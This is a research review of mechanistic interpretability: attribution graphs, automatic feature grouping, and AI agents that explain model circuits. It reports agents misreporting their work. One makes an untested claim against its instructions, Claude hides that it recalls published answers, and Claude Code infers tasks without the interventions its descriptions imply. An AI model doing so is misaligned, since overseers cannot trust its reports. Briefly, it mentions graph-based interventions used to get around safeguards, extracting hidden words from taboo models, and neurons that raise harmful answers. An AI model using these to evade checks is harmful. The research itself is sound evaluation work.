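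So 72.8% is the share of state pairs for which some setting worked. Someone who had to choose one combination in advance and use it for every pair would have succeeded 43.6% of the time at best. (For founders, the paper also reports a best-attempt figure of 50.0% in a different comparison.)

Leaving out the groups for the item in the question usually helped. For books, amplifying the character, book and author groups together worked for only about 6% of pairs, while amplifying just the book and author groups worked for two thirds. The character groups seem to represent what the model has read, so switching them on at full strength disrupts the answer without helping to choose it.

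The most informative results come from amplifying only the features for the middle step, such as those for *The Hunger Games*. If the model then names Suzanne Collins, it must have got from the book to the author by itself. Amplifying "Say (Suzanne)" and getting "Suzanne", by contrast, mostly confirms that the feature does what its name suggests. Amplifying the middle step alone worked for 63.3% of book pairs, compared with 10.0% for the author groups alone, which is good evidence that the book is a real step in the calculation. It worked for 24.1% of state pairs, 9.1% of company pairs and 1.1% of painter pairs.

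Some failures showed that a group's name was wrong. When the researchers tried to change Gemma's answer from the founder of Microsoft to the founder of Oculus, they amplified the groups named after Oculus, and Gemma answered "Rift", the company's headset. The features that the rules had assigned to the company apparently stood for its product. In another case, the Kansas features made the model name Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka.

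### Why random features are a necessary comparison

Multiplying hundreds of features by −2 or 20 is a large change, and the original answer may disappear simply because the model no longer works properly. Birardi and Paulo therefore repeated every swap with matched random features. For each group of features, they drew a set of the same size, spread over the same layers, from features outside all the concept groups. They drew three such sets per pair.

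The random features removed the original answer in 83.4% of state swaps, close to the 92.8% for the labelled groups. For the other three kinds of question, they removed it more often than the labelled groups did. But they almost never produced the right new answer (last column of the table). Removing an answer is therefore weak support for a group's label, much weaker than producing a specific new answer. So the fall in "Austin" when ADAG's "Dallas Texas" cluster was silent is suggestive but not decisive. The better evidence is that most other clusters had almost no effect.

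The control had fewer chances to succeed than the labelled groups, with three random draws against seven combinations. The researchers ran the same search for a better strength on the random features, and report that the best random attempt succeeded for 0.7% of state pairs. This conflicts with the 4.6% in the table, since the best of several attempts can't do worse than the average one, so the two figures were probably scored differently. The discrepancy doesn't undermine the main result. If each random draw succeeds for 4.6% of pairs, three draws can succeed for at most 13.8%, far below the 43.6% for one fixed combination of labelled groups.

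Features outside every concept group may matter less to the answer, so the researchers also took the most influential features, in order, until their total influence matched that of the labelled groups. These features succeeded for 4.2% of state pairs. For painters, the difference between labelled and influential features was not statistically significant.

### Automatic and human groups on the Dallas graph

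The hand-annotated Gemma graph of the Dallas prompt allowed a direct comparison with human work. Birardi and Paulo took the questions for the other 49 states and tried to turn each answer into "Austin", using different sets of features from the Dallas graph:

| Features amplified | States redirected to "Austin" | Average features per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 of 49 | 97 |
| Human groups | 38 of 49 | 4 |
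| 100 most influential features | 6 of 49 | 100 |
| 21 most influential features | 3 of 49 | 21 |
| Human features with the group names shuffled | 0 of 49 | 3 |

The automatic groups did about as well as the human ones, since a difference of two states is too small to mean anything. But the person picked only 22 features, while the automatic pipeline sorted 458 into eight groups, and a short list matters to someone who wants to check each feature. The human groups also needed less amplification, with a typical strength of 2 against 4 for the automatic groups.

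The experiment compares only the features that pushed toward "Austin". In every row, including the one for the human groups, the researchers suppressed the original state using the automatic groups, about 1,253 features per state, because no human annotations existed for the other 49 questions. As before, each state counted as redirected if any combination of groups worked, while the influential features were added as a single block.

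That last difference matters a great deal. In an earlier run, the researchers had given the influential features the automatic labels, so that these could also be tried as "state only" or "state and capital". The 21 most influential features then redirected 63% of the states, and the 200 most influential redirected 82%, the same as the full automatic groups. The researchers rejected this version as unfair to their method because the control was borrowing its labels. But it also shows that choosing features by influence works well once someone knows which of them stand for the city and should be left out. Most of the value comes from sorting features into those three kinds, and a fairly coarse grouping may be enough for that.

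### How much of a mechanism this recovers

Because both systems use measured behaviour, they can connect a group of features to the model's answer before anyone has named the group, which grouping by description could not do. The experiments on both systems show that many of the groups are causally relevant, but they show less about how the groups work together because they looked only at the final answer. A complete account of the Dallas prompt would also predict how suppressing one group changes the others, an effect that the tests on Claude measured. Birardi and Paulo do not claim to have identified Gemma's full mechanism. Their swaps let attention change while the graphs treat it as fixed, which may explain some of the failures.

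The evidence also comes mostly from questions whose mechanism people already understood. Birardi and Paulo tested swaps only on two-step factual questions in English, using a model with 2 billion parameters. ADAG was applied to a model with 32 billion parameters, but again on state capitals. Probe prompting would struggle with a surprising mechanism, because the language model that writes the probes starts from a list of concepts that researchers expect to find. For Claude's rhyming couplet, such a list might include the carrot, the hunger and the rhyme, but probably not a plan, made before Claude started the line, to end it with "rabbit".

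ADAG needs no such list, and its study of medical advice comes closest to a discovery. Before the analysis, nobody had tied the harmful answers to 23 neurons driven by one adjective in the request. A person could have found the adjective with less effort by deleting words from the request one at a time, but the clusters also show where to intervene inside the model. In the two cases where a cluster's label matched its effect, intervening on 13 and 23 neurons raised the harmful-answer rate from 28% to around 90%.

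## Can an AI agent form and test an explanation without a person?

In 2025, Neel Nanda and Jack Lindsey asked whether agents could automate "the full hypothesis generation + validation loop", in a joint post that Lindsey and colleagues published on Neuronpedia. An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a program that runs an experiment, and uses each result to decide what to do next.

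They divided the question into forming hypotheses and testing them. For forming hypotheses, they asked whether a language model could simply guess how another model does a task, whether an agent would do better if it could choose its own prompts and read the outputs, and how well a language model could interpret an attribution graph, given the right instructions. For testing, they asked whether software could run the interventions, invent unusual inputs and design probes, which are small classifiers that check whether a model represents a particular concept.

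On the Dallas prompt, the loop would go like this:

1. Propose a mechanism, such as Dallas → Texas → Austin.
2. Predict what an intervention should do if the mechanism is right. Suppressing the "Texas" features should make "Austin" less likely and leave "say a capital" almost unchanged.
3. Run the intervention on the original model.
4. If the prediction fails, revise the mechanism and go back to step 2.

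Automatic grouping systems do not reach step 4. Patel and colleagues ran interventions on the groups GPT-5 mini had made, but did not use the results to revise the groups or their names. The problem is clearest in *ADAG*, where silencing the cluster labelled "first operand echo" made the echo more likely. An agent working in a loop could use that result to rename the cluster.

An agent can also go wrong in ways a fixed pipeline can't, because it chooses its own experiments. It may choose ones that could never disprove its explanation, or stop before running any.

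### An agent that reads attribution graphs

*Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026), a paper for two workshops at the machine learning conference ICML, describes the system closest to what Nanda and Lindsey had in mind. A user asks a question about a model in ordinary language, such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features. Several cooperating agents then look for the answer in an attribution graph, following its edges from node to node much as a person does by clicking through the interface.

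Tan and colleagues used off-the-shelf language models without extra training. For each kind of question, they wrote a "skill", a set of instructions in plain language, and paired it with tools, such as one that steers a transcoder feature. Handling a new kind of question would therefore mean writing a new skill, which is much less work than training a model. The free library by Hanna and colleagues already covers most of the basic operations.

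They tested the system on three tasks. In the first, the agents had to find spurious features in the circuit behind a classifier. *Sparse Feature Circuits* describes how a person does this. Its classifier predicted someone's profession from a short biography, but the researchers had chosen training data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person inspected every feature in the classifier's circuit and switched off those unrelated to profession. The repaired classifier did as well as one trained on balanced data. Inspecting the features one by one is the slow part, and an agent could take it over.

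The second task was to extract a secret word from "taboo" models, which researchers have trained to hide it. This is a good test because the researchers know the word, so nobody has to judge whether an explanation is satisfying. Nanda and Lindsey had recommended tests of this kind, from easy ones with a single hidden word, like this one, to harder ones with a complicated hidden goal. The third task tested whether interventions found through the graph could get around a model's safeguards.

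On all three tasks, Circuit Oracle performed about as well as, or better than, specialised methods that didn't use the graph. A general system that can match three specialised ones is useful, but where it only tied with them, someone who just wanted the answer could have got it without a graph.

Agents also get credit on these tasks for a correct answer however they reach it. An agent could find a secret word from one feature with an obvious label without learning how the model keeps the word out of its output. Tan and colleagues call the tasks proxies, and success on them is better evidence that agents can find things in a graph than that they can explain a mechanism.

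### Comparing an agent with human experts

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, from March 2026, compares an agent's explanations with those that people have published. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, explained whole MLP layers and attention heads, without using attribution graphs or transcoder features. A layer has several attention heads, each with its own way of selecting which earlier tokens to copy from.

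The agent had three main tools:

- **Logit lens:** This converts a component's output directly into probabilities for the next token, as if no later layers existed.
- **Activation patching:** This replaces a component's output with its output on a different prompt and measures how the answer changes.
- **Attention patterns:** These are the weights that a head gives to each earlier token.

A person supplied 20 prompts for a task and a list of the components in the circuit that performs it. The agent studied one component at a time, starting with logit lens results and attention patterns for ten of the prompts. It then proposed several hypotheses and ran experiments to choose between them, repeating these steps until it judged its explanation good enough. The instructions required patching because the other tools can show what a component does but not whether the answer depends on it. The agent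 averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components by reading the finished descriptions, without running new experiments.

In one of these runs, the agent studied head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small on the name task that Chen and colleagues used in their pruning tests, where the model has to work out that John is giving a drink to Mary. In the first results, the head attended mostly to the person who was not giving anything. The agent listed five possible explanations. For example, the head might attend to the recipient of a gift, to whoever is not acting, or to a name early in the sentence. To separate these, the agent wrote new sentences in which people talked or listened instead of giving, swapped the order of the names and added a third person. It concluded that the head works from the word "to", finds a person who is not acting, and promotes that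 person's name. This agrees well with the published account, in which the head is a "name mover".

In its write-up, the agent also claimed that the specialisation "makes evolutionary sense" because human interactions follow predictable patterns. No experiment tested this, and the agent's instructions were to avoid unsupported assumptions.

The team ran the agent on six circuits that people had already explained. Two were for the task with Mary and John, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M, another small model. The others covered the greater-than task, acronyms, remembering the colours of objects, and tracking which box contains which object. The smallest circuit had 8 heads and the largest, in LLaMA-7B, had 64. GPT-5, acting as a judge, matched each of the agent's explanations to one of the human explanations for that circuit. The agent often reached the right explanation, but not consistently,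 and the team considered its results competitive with the human analyses.

In the same paper, the team also gave Claude a fixed batch of results from the same tools and asked for an explanation in a single pass. This one-shot version could not run its own experiments but scored about as well as the agent, which is a reason to doubt that the loop was responsible for the agent's score.

### Why agreement with published explanations proves little

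The human explanations used to grade the agent were not always reliable. Head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M has the published label "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When the team checked 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label may be reasonable for the prompts that the original researchers studied, but it is at best incomplete, and an agent that described the head differently would lose marks.

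A larger disagreement was over the box-tracking circuit, where the published account classes 40 heads as "value fetchers", which look up the object in the box and copy it to the end of the sentence. The team tested all 40 on 500 examples, measuring how often each head attended most to the right object, how often its output favoured a wrong one, and how often replacing its output made the right answer more likely. Several heads did not behave like value fetchers. In some of these disagreements, the agent's explanation was more accurate than the published one but was scored as a mistake.

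The comparison also did not score how the agent reached its conclusion, so the agent got no credit for writing new sentences to test whether a hypothesis generalised, which the one-shot version could not do. That may be why the two scored alike. The first batch of results may also have contained most of the information needed to understand these circuits, so the extra experiments added little.

The more serious problem is that Claude had seen the answers. When the team asked it, without any tools, what it knew about the GPT-2 small circuit for the task with Mary and John, it listed the published roles and their layer and head numbers. GPT-5, the judge, could also recall parts of the circuit.

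Nobody would have noticed from the agent's work that Claude knew the answer. Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations used different words from the original paper. Both versions also made mistakes, even though the model could recite the answer when asked, so an imperfect score is poor evidence that a model has not memorised something.

Claude could also guess well when it had not memorised the answer. It reported that it did not recognise the box-tracking circuit, but then described roughly the published mechanism. People have explained only a few circuits in detail, mostly for simple tasks, so there are not many plausible answers to choose from.

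The team tested how much the evidence mattered by mixing random noise into the tool results for the task with Mary and John. A setting of 0 left the results untouched, and a setting of 1 replaced them with shuffled values. Accuracy fell sharply for both versions once the setting passed 0.7, so they were using the results and not only reciting. Below that, accuracy hardly changed. The test can't show whether Claude saw the real pattern through moderate noise or used its memory to fill in what the noise had hidden.

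### Judging groups without an answer key

The team proposed a test that needs no human explanations. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging them should make little difference to the model. The test exchanges them in two steps. It first swaps the weights that decide where each head attends (KQ) and measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move, then does the same with the weights that decide what each head copies (OV). The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is the average of the two effects:

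dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and is 0 when they are identical. The team measured the distance between every pair of heads on 40 examples per task, then calculated the silhouette score of each grouping. As with the clusters in *ADAG*, a higher score means more distinct groups.

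| Task and model | Random groups | Published human groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run | One-shot, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms, GPT-2 small | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects, GPT-2 medium | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
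| Objects in boxes, LLaMA-7B | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

The greater-than circuit is missing, presumably because one of its two groups consists of MLP layers and the test works only on heads.

Human experts scored higher than the agent's average on all five circuits, so the apparent tie in the first comparison does not hold up here. The gap is small on two circuits and large on the box-tracking circuit, which has the most heads. The agent's best run beat the human grouping on three circuits. This is less impressive because each figure is the best of fifteen attempts, but the swap test can identify the best one without a person. Groupings with higher scores also tended to agree more with the human ones. This pattern was clear on four circuits and absent on Pythia.

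The test applies to the groups, not their descriptions, so heads that do the same job would score well even if the agent had misunderstood that job. The team presents the method as a first step that leaves the other problems open.

### Circuits whose answer is known in advance

Another way to deal with uncertain reference explanations is to build models whose mechanism the researchers already know. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 84 such models, with 163 components to explain. Each is a small transformer that carries out a short program, such as counting or sorting. The training procedure ties each component to a step of the program, so the code provides the correct explanation. The benchmark leaves out the task with Mary and John because the agents might have memorised it.

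The agent HyVE studies one component of a model at a time. It writes and runs code to observe the component, proposes a hypothesis, and writes and runs an experiment to test it. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries again, up to three times. One of the models outputs, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x, so the input "c, x, a" gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. The agent found that the size of the first MLP layer's output differed between x and other letters, and hypothesized that the layer detects x. To test this, it swapped the layer's activity between x and other letters. If the hypothesis was right, the swap should make the model count other letters as x and fail to count actual x's.

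Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models. Two judge models scored each written explanation, and the lower score counted. The last row of the table comes from two people who rated the plans for 17 components.

| Measure | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components put in the right one of five categories | 76% | 79% | 74% | 67% |
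| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Whole tasks described correctly | 83% | 75% | 63% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 80% | 93% | 52% | 62% |
| Soundness of test plans (0 to 2) | 1.41 | 1.24 | 1.71 | 0.71 |

The category scores are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 components belong to one category, so an agent that always chose that category would be right 44% of the time. The descriptions are a harder test, and even the best models scored only a little over half the possible points.

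In the same sample of 17 components, the three stronger models almost always formed hypotheses that followed from their observations. They had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but nearly half its code crashed. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its experiments often tested only part of the claim. In one run, an agent claimed that a layer gathers information from earlier words to detect spam, then planned an experiment that didn't test the part about earlier words. Newer models write code more reliably, so crashes are probably less of a problem now. Weak experiments are harder to notice than crashes because the code still runs and produces a result.

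When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, the share of tasks described correctly fell by 14 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Claude, but only 3 for GPT-5.4 and 1 for Qwen. So the testing loop helped here, unlike in the March study, and it seems to have helped most where the agent could carry out its tests.

Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, also attempted 31 of the tasks, running on the same Claude Sonnet 4.6 but choosing its own method. It described about 77% of them correctly, the same share as HyVE. But it ran an intervention in only 15 cases. In 12 it only observed the model, and in the other 4 it inferred the task from example inputs and outputs without loading the model. A reader could not identify those four from the final descriptions alone.

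Circuits in the benchmark are far smaller than an attribution graph. They have two components on average and never more than ten, and the agent receives the list of components at the start. To try something more natural, Khan and colleagues used a circuit of ten components with which Llama-3-8B adds three numbers. One of them had co-written the paper that identified it, which came out after the stated training cutoffs of the models, so memorisation is less likely. Three people rated the explanations:

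| Agent's model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini, which had written the best explanations on the benchmark, did by far the worst on this circuit. Some of the circuit's components have output that points toward the right answer, but switching them off changes little. Gemini often took the direction of the output as proof that a component had a causal role. Ten components are too few to rank the models reliably, but the reversal is a reason not to choose an agent for real circuits by its score on artificial ones. Khan and colleagues conclude that agents are useful now as assistants to human researchers, who should be able to see which tests failed or never ran.

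### Agents in working research

Companies have started to use both attribution graphs and agents in their interpretability work, but there is little public evidence that they use the two together. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, Anthropic lists attribution graphs among the interpretability methods it tried as "practical tools" in its alignment assessment, which looks for signs that the model might deceive or sabotage. This shows that the graphs are used outside research papers, but not whether people or agents read them. In 2025, researchers at Goodfire published lessons from using agents for open-ended interpretability experiments, but Khan and colleagues note that this work did not cover explaining circuits.

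*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most ambitious academic system, in which separate agents propose a hypothesis, run the experiments, check the results and decide what to revise. In the published case studies, all four agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7, with GPT-5.4 as an additional reviewer. The agents can use a database of 13,000 studies of how AI models work and a library of 32 analysis methods. People set the research goal and the criteria for success, and can step in at any stage.

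Wang and colleagues tested how reliably the system runs experiments by having it reproduce 16 published papers. It did better than Claude Code and an earlier automated research system. This test is limited because the published results may have been in the model's training data, a weakness the March study identified. The system's new findings are more informative because no published answer existed.

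One of these concerns how a model responds to a claim that conflicts with its stored knowledge. The 2026 World Cup final was held in New Jersey. If a user mentions that James believes it was in Los Angeles, a model may wrongly give Los Angeles as the real location, or wrongly answer New Jersey when asked what James believes. Mechanist ranked the attention heads of Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, by their importance for these two questions and switched off the top ones.

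Switching off a single head in layer 4 cut the model's accuracy on what James believes from 0.86 to 0.34. Accuracy on the real location stayed at 0.71, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Switching off three other heads instead cut accuracy on the real location from 0.78 to 0.21 and raised accuracy on James's belief to 1.00.

Opposite changes in the two scores are better evidence than a single drop would be. Damage to a model often makes its answers worse in general, as happened with the random features in Birardi and Paulo's swaps, but general damage would not move the two scores in opposite directions. The result still covers less than a traced circuit does, because it identifies heads that matter for each question, in a small model, but not the steps by which those heads produce the answer.

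## Which failures would remain if reading a graph took no time?

Even if software labeled and grouped every node instantly, it could not explain an answer whose deciding step was missing from the graph. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of their prompts and did not publish a count of what went wrong with the others. The companion paper by Ameisen and colleagues describes the main causes, most of them with an example prompt. From these descriptions we can work out which failures faster reading could fix, but not how common each one is.

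### When attention decides the answer

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and it continued with "Sally". The graph had direct edges from "Sally" features at the first mention of the name to features that favour saying "Sally". This is correct but uninformative, since anyone can see that the name came up earlier. The graph doesn't explain why the model copied that word and not another one, which it probably did because "Sally" came after "Aunt" and the latest word is again "Aunt". Researchers had already explained this behaviour, called induction, in tiny two-layer models, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph could be seen as a step backwards.

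Attribution graphs don't show why a model attends to one token rather than another, because the software freezes attention. For example, one prompt asked when World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Claude answered B. In the graph, this answer traced back to a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)". The step in which the model picked 1945 out of the three dates was missing, so more time with the graph would not have helped.

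Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, described a way to recover the missing step. A head gives each earlier position a score, and the scores determine how much it copies from each. The score depends on the residual stream at two positions: the one that receives the information (the query) and the one that may supply it (the key). If each residual stream is written as a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

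score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ · bⱼ · (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Here aᵢ and uᵢ are the activation and vector of a feature at the query, bⱼ and vⱼ are the same for a feature at the key, and W is a matrix of the head's weights. The software lists the largest terms, and a person uses them to identify which pairs of features made the head attend.

The researchers also needed to know which heads carried each edge. This is hard with transcoders, because information can pass through a chain of heads between two distant features. With five layers in between and 10 heads in each, there are 11⁵ possible chains, or about 161,000, since a chain can also skip any layer. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge joins neighbouring layers and passes through at most one head at a time. But they lost the exact arithmetic of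 transcoder graphs, because edges that pass through an MLP are approximations that may hold only for the prompt being studied.

On the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads attended to names, especially names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers turned down the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only in the calculation of these heads' attention scores, Claude stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic aunt names instead. This required changing about 3–10% of all heads, probably because other heads start attending when the first ones stop. On the World War II question, the heads attended more to positions with "correct answer" features, and the researchers could change Claude's choice by suppressing those features at option B and adding them at another option.

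Claude's answer can depend on which attention heads carry the information. Claude says "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The researchers expected it to work out the colour of a banana and compare this with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence that it did. In both graphs, the features behind the answer received strong inputs from "banana" features, and no difference between those inputs explained the opposite answers. The difference was in the heads, with one set attending to "banana" when the colour fitted and another when it clashed. Someone with only the original kind of graph could not have told the two cases apart. On the yellow prompt, adding a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one in the heads' inputs changed the answer to "No". The same heads also helped to check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

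Kamath and colleagues presented case studies and did not report how many previously unexplained prompts their method let them explain. The method also adds a lot to read. If 100 features are active at each of two positions, one head's score for that pair of positions has 10,000 terms, one for each pair of features, and several unrelated terms can matter at once. When Claude completed "Aunt Mary" with "Sue", one contribution came from "Mary" matching "the token after Mary", and a separate one came from both positions having features for the name of an aunt or uncle. A label that fits a head on one prompt may also not fit it on others. According to the introduction to HeadVis, a tool for inspecting heads, on Anthropic's interpretability site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, a head can behave quite differently on varied text than on one specific dataset.

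### Putting attention into the graph

Other researchers have tried to give attention its own features. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces the attention layers of a two-layer model with a sparse substitute called Lorsa, and the MLP layers with transcoders. The resulting graph showed an induction circuit, but the model was too weak to do much else worth tracing.

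The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since scaled the idea up to Qwen3-1.7B, in what it calls complete replacement models. In Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, attention units appear as triangles among the round transcoder nodes. Selecting a triangle lists the query and key features that contributed most to its attention, individually and in pairs, so a reader can use the graph itself to investigate why information moved. Lin and colleagues did not report in their announcement how many more prompts can be explained this way.

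Adding attention units may also replace one kind of failure with another. Kamath and colleagues had tried using sparse autoencoders on the output of each attention layer, and also multitoken transcoders, which predict a layer's output from the whole text so far. In both designs, errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph, so they chose residual-stream autoencoders instead. Lorsa graphs might have the same problem on harder prompts, which would matter to anyone hoping to use them widely.

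The clearest measured gain comes from changing the model itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares ordinary GPT-2 with a version trained further so that its heads attend to fewer positions. On ten pruned graphs, the sparse version needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attribution through attention. In one example, five heads accounted for 80%, compared with more than forty in the original. The sparse version's mechanism is much quicker to read, but it may differ from the original's, so an investigator can't assume that it explains something the original model wrote.

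*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looks for a small number of interpretable directions that queries and keys share, which could shorten the list of query-key feature pairs. Most graph work has not yet adopted any of these methods. The neuron graphs by Arora and colleagues, the image-model graphs by Mazur and colleagues, and the graphs in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) all still freeze attention.

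### When the trail ends at an error node

Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude for an Office macro that searches for passwords, writing the request with scrambled letters and random capitals. Claude refused. The graph contained features related to refusal near the end of the prompt, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the researchers could not find out what had made Claude recognise the request as harmful.

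The transcoder's training data probably included little scrambled text like this. A reader could trace a normally spelled version of the request, where the transcoder has features for the words, but that wouldn't explain how Claude understood the scrambled one, which was the original question.

Error nodes also interfere with more ordinary prompts. On the World War II question, Kamath and colleagues tried to trace how the "correct answer" features became active on 1945. The graph suggested that these features combined features for the date with features for the end of the war, but error nodes hid the inputs from other positions, and the researchers had to stop there. In their joint post on circuit research, Lindsey and colleagues wrote that in many cases error nodes are "simply too prevalent" to trace the important circuits.

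The obvious remedy is a better transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues found that switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders helped most, and that adding features brought large but diminishing gains. Recent improvements have been smaller. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four designs on 100 prompts. The best one keeps a fixed number of the most active features per token, in any mix of layers. With both limited to 360 active features, it scored 0.04 higher on replacement and 0.008 higher on completeness than a design that gives each layer a fixed share. The replacement gain means readers could trace about four more percentage points of the influence back to the prompt without meeting an error. A few more graphs might become traceable, but an error-filled one like the macro request probably would not.

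Scores can also improve simply because there are more active features to read. In the same comparison, the design with the worst reconstruction had the second-best replacement score. It had 452 active features per token, which gave influence more paths that avoid error nodes.

Neuron graphs avoid error nodes, but their neurons can be hard to label. A neuron that is active on many unrelated kinds of text may be as hard to interpret as an error node.

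### Features whose silence matters

"Can't answer" features are active by default when Claude responds to a user, and features for familiar people or known facts suppress them. The "can't answer" features are inactive when Claude is asked about Michael Jordan and active when it is asked about "Michael Batkin", an invented person.

An attribution graph contains only active features, so the graph for a question about Michael Jordan leaves out the suppression that allowed Claude to answer. To use invented numbers, suppose a "can't answer" feature gets an input of +3 from the start of the response and −4 from the features for Jordan. The total of −1 is below the threshold, so the feature's activation is zero, and the graph includes neither the feature nor the −4 input.

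Default attribution graphs omit inactive features, which matters most when the model should have declined to answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced a case in which Claude attributed a made-up paper to a real researcher, apparently because it recognised the name and treated this as a sign that it could answer. The default graph would not show the features whose inactivity explains the error.

Unlike the contents of an error node, the influences that suppressed an inactive feature are easy to compute once researchers know which feature to add to the graph. The difficulty is choosing from a transcoder's tens of millions of inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues compared pairs of prompts, one with a real person and one with an invented person, and kept the features that were active in at least one of the two. This works well, but whoever writes the pair must already suspect that the model's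 familiarity with the person matters.

Software could write hundreds of such pairs, varying a different thing in each. Ameisen and colleagues also suggest looking for features that are "one ablation away" from being active, by switching off active features one at a time and recording which others become active. On a 20-token prompt with 235 active features per token, this would take 4,700 runs of the model, which is tedious by hand but easy to automate. This search could still miss features that several near-duplicates suppress together, because switching off just one of the near-duplicates might not activate them.

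Kamath and colleagues' method has a similar limitation. Positions compete for a head's attention, so its attention to one word depends partly on its low scores for the others. The method calculates those low scores too, but a person has to search them for the ones that matter.

### Features that are too narrow

Features can be narrower than the concept a reader cares about, as with the twelve "during" prompts that had no active feature in common. A related problem is feature absorption, in which specific features take over part of a general one, which may leave a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles.

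Narrow features mostly add reading time on a single prompt, because a person can group them together. Automatic methods already do much of this grouping, so narrow features are probably the weakest reason to expect failures to persist once reading a graph takes no time.

Even if reading a graph took no time, a researcher could still miss a mechanism that two prompts share. Their graphs may have no "say during" feature in common even though the model does the same thing in both. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the amount of sharing they find between prompts as a lower bound.

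Ameisen and colleagues think the real solution is a transcoder with both broad and narrow features, so that a reader can choose the level of detail. They mention Matryoshka autoencoders as a step in this direction. These train nested sets of features so that the smallest set must work by itself. They don't measure how much these autoencoders would improve graphs.

Training a larger transcoder reduces errors but makes features narrower. So the simplest treatment for error nodes makes this problem worse.

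### How closely the stand-in matches the model

Everything in a graph describes the local replacement model, so a fast reader could describe that model perfectly and still be wrong about Claude.

Influence in the graph has a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching features off. This is high enough to make influence a good guide to which experiments to run, but too low to trust any particular connection without testing it. The correlation also covers only short distances, because each change spanned about three layers.

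Ameisen and colleagues ran a stricter test on their 18-layer research model. They made the same change to the original model and to the local replacement model, then compared the effects in later layers. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two effects of equal size with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would have a normalised squared error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the replacement model probably got the size of the effect about right after one layer and its direction somewhat wrong.

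The disagreement grew over further layers. The direction became gradually less accurate, and the size could become extremely inaccurate, especially with larger transcoders. The researchers suspect that this is because the local replacement model freezes the factors by which the original rescales its residual stream, so nothing limits a growing disturbance. Per-layer transcoders did about as well on direction. Their squared error was lower after one layer, but their errors built up slightly faster. The researchers also froze attention in both models, so the comparison leaves out any disagreement caused by attention shifting in response to the change.

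The published interventions worked well despite this because they tested only coarse predictions. Researchers usually changed whole groups of features, checked whether other groups went up or down, and reported the range of layers that gave the largest effect. A graph also predicts the effect of each feature on every other, and most of these detailed predictions remain untested.

The stand-in model may also use different steps from the original model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph lacks this loop, but the original model may have it.

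Copying each layer more accurately does not necessarily make the whole replacement model behave more like the original. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares transcoders with sparse versions of the model's own neurons on reconstruction, which is how well they copy each MLP's output, and replacement, which is how well the whole model works with the copies in place. Transcoders did better than one neuron version and worse than another on reconstruction, but on replacement their output probabilities diverged from the original model's substantially more than those of any neuron version.

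### One graph records one run

An attribution graph can show how a model computed 57 + 39, but not how it adds in general. Lindsey and colleagues compare a graph to an "execution trace", a log of what a program did on one occasion. Such a log is enough for an investigator who only wants to know why a model gave one particular answer. But someone who wants to predict what the model will do next needs the general rule, which they can't learn by reading one log faster.

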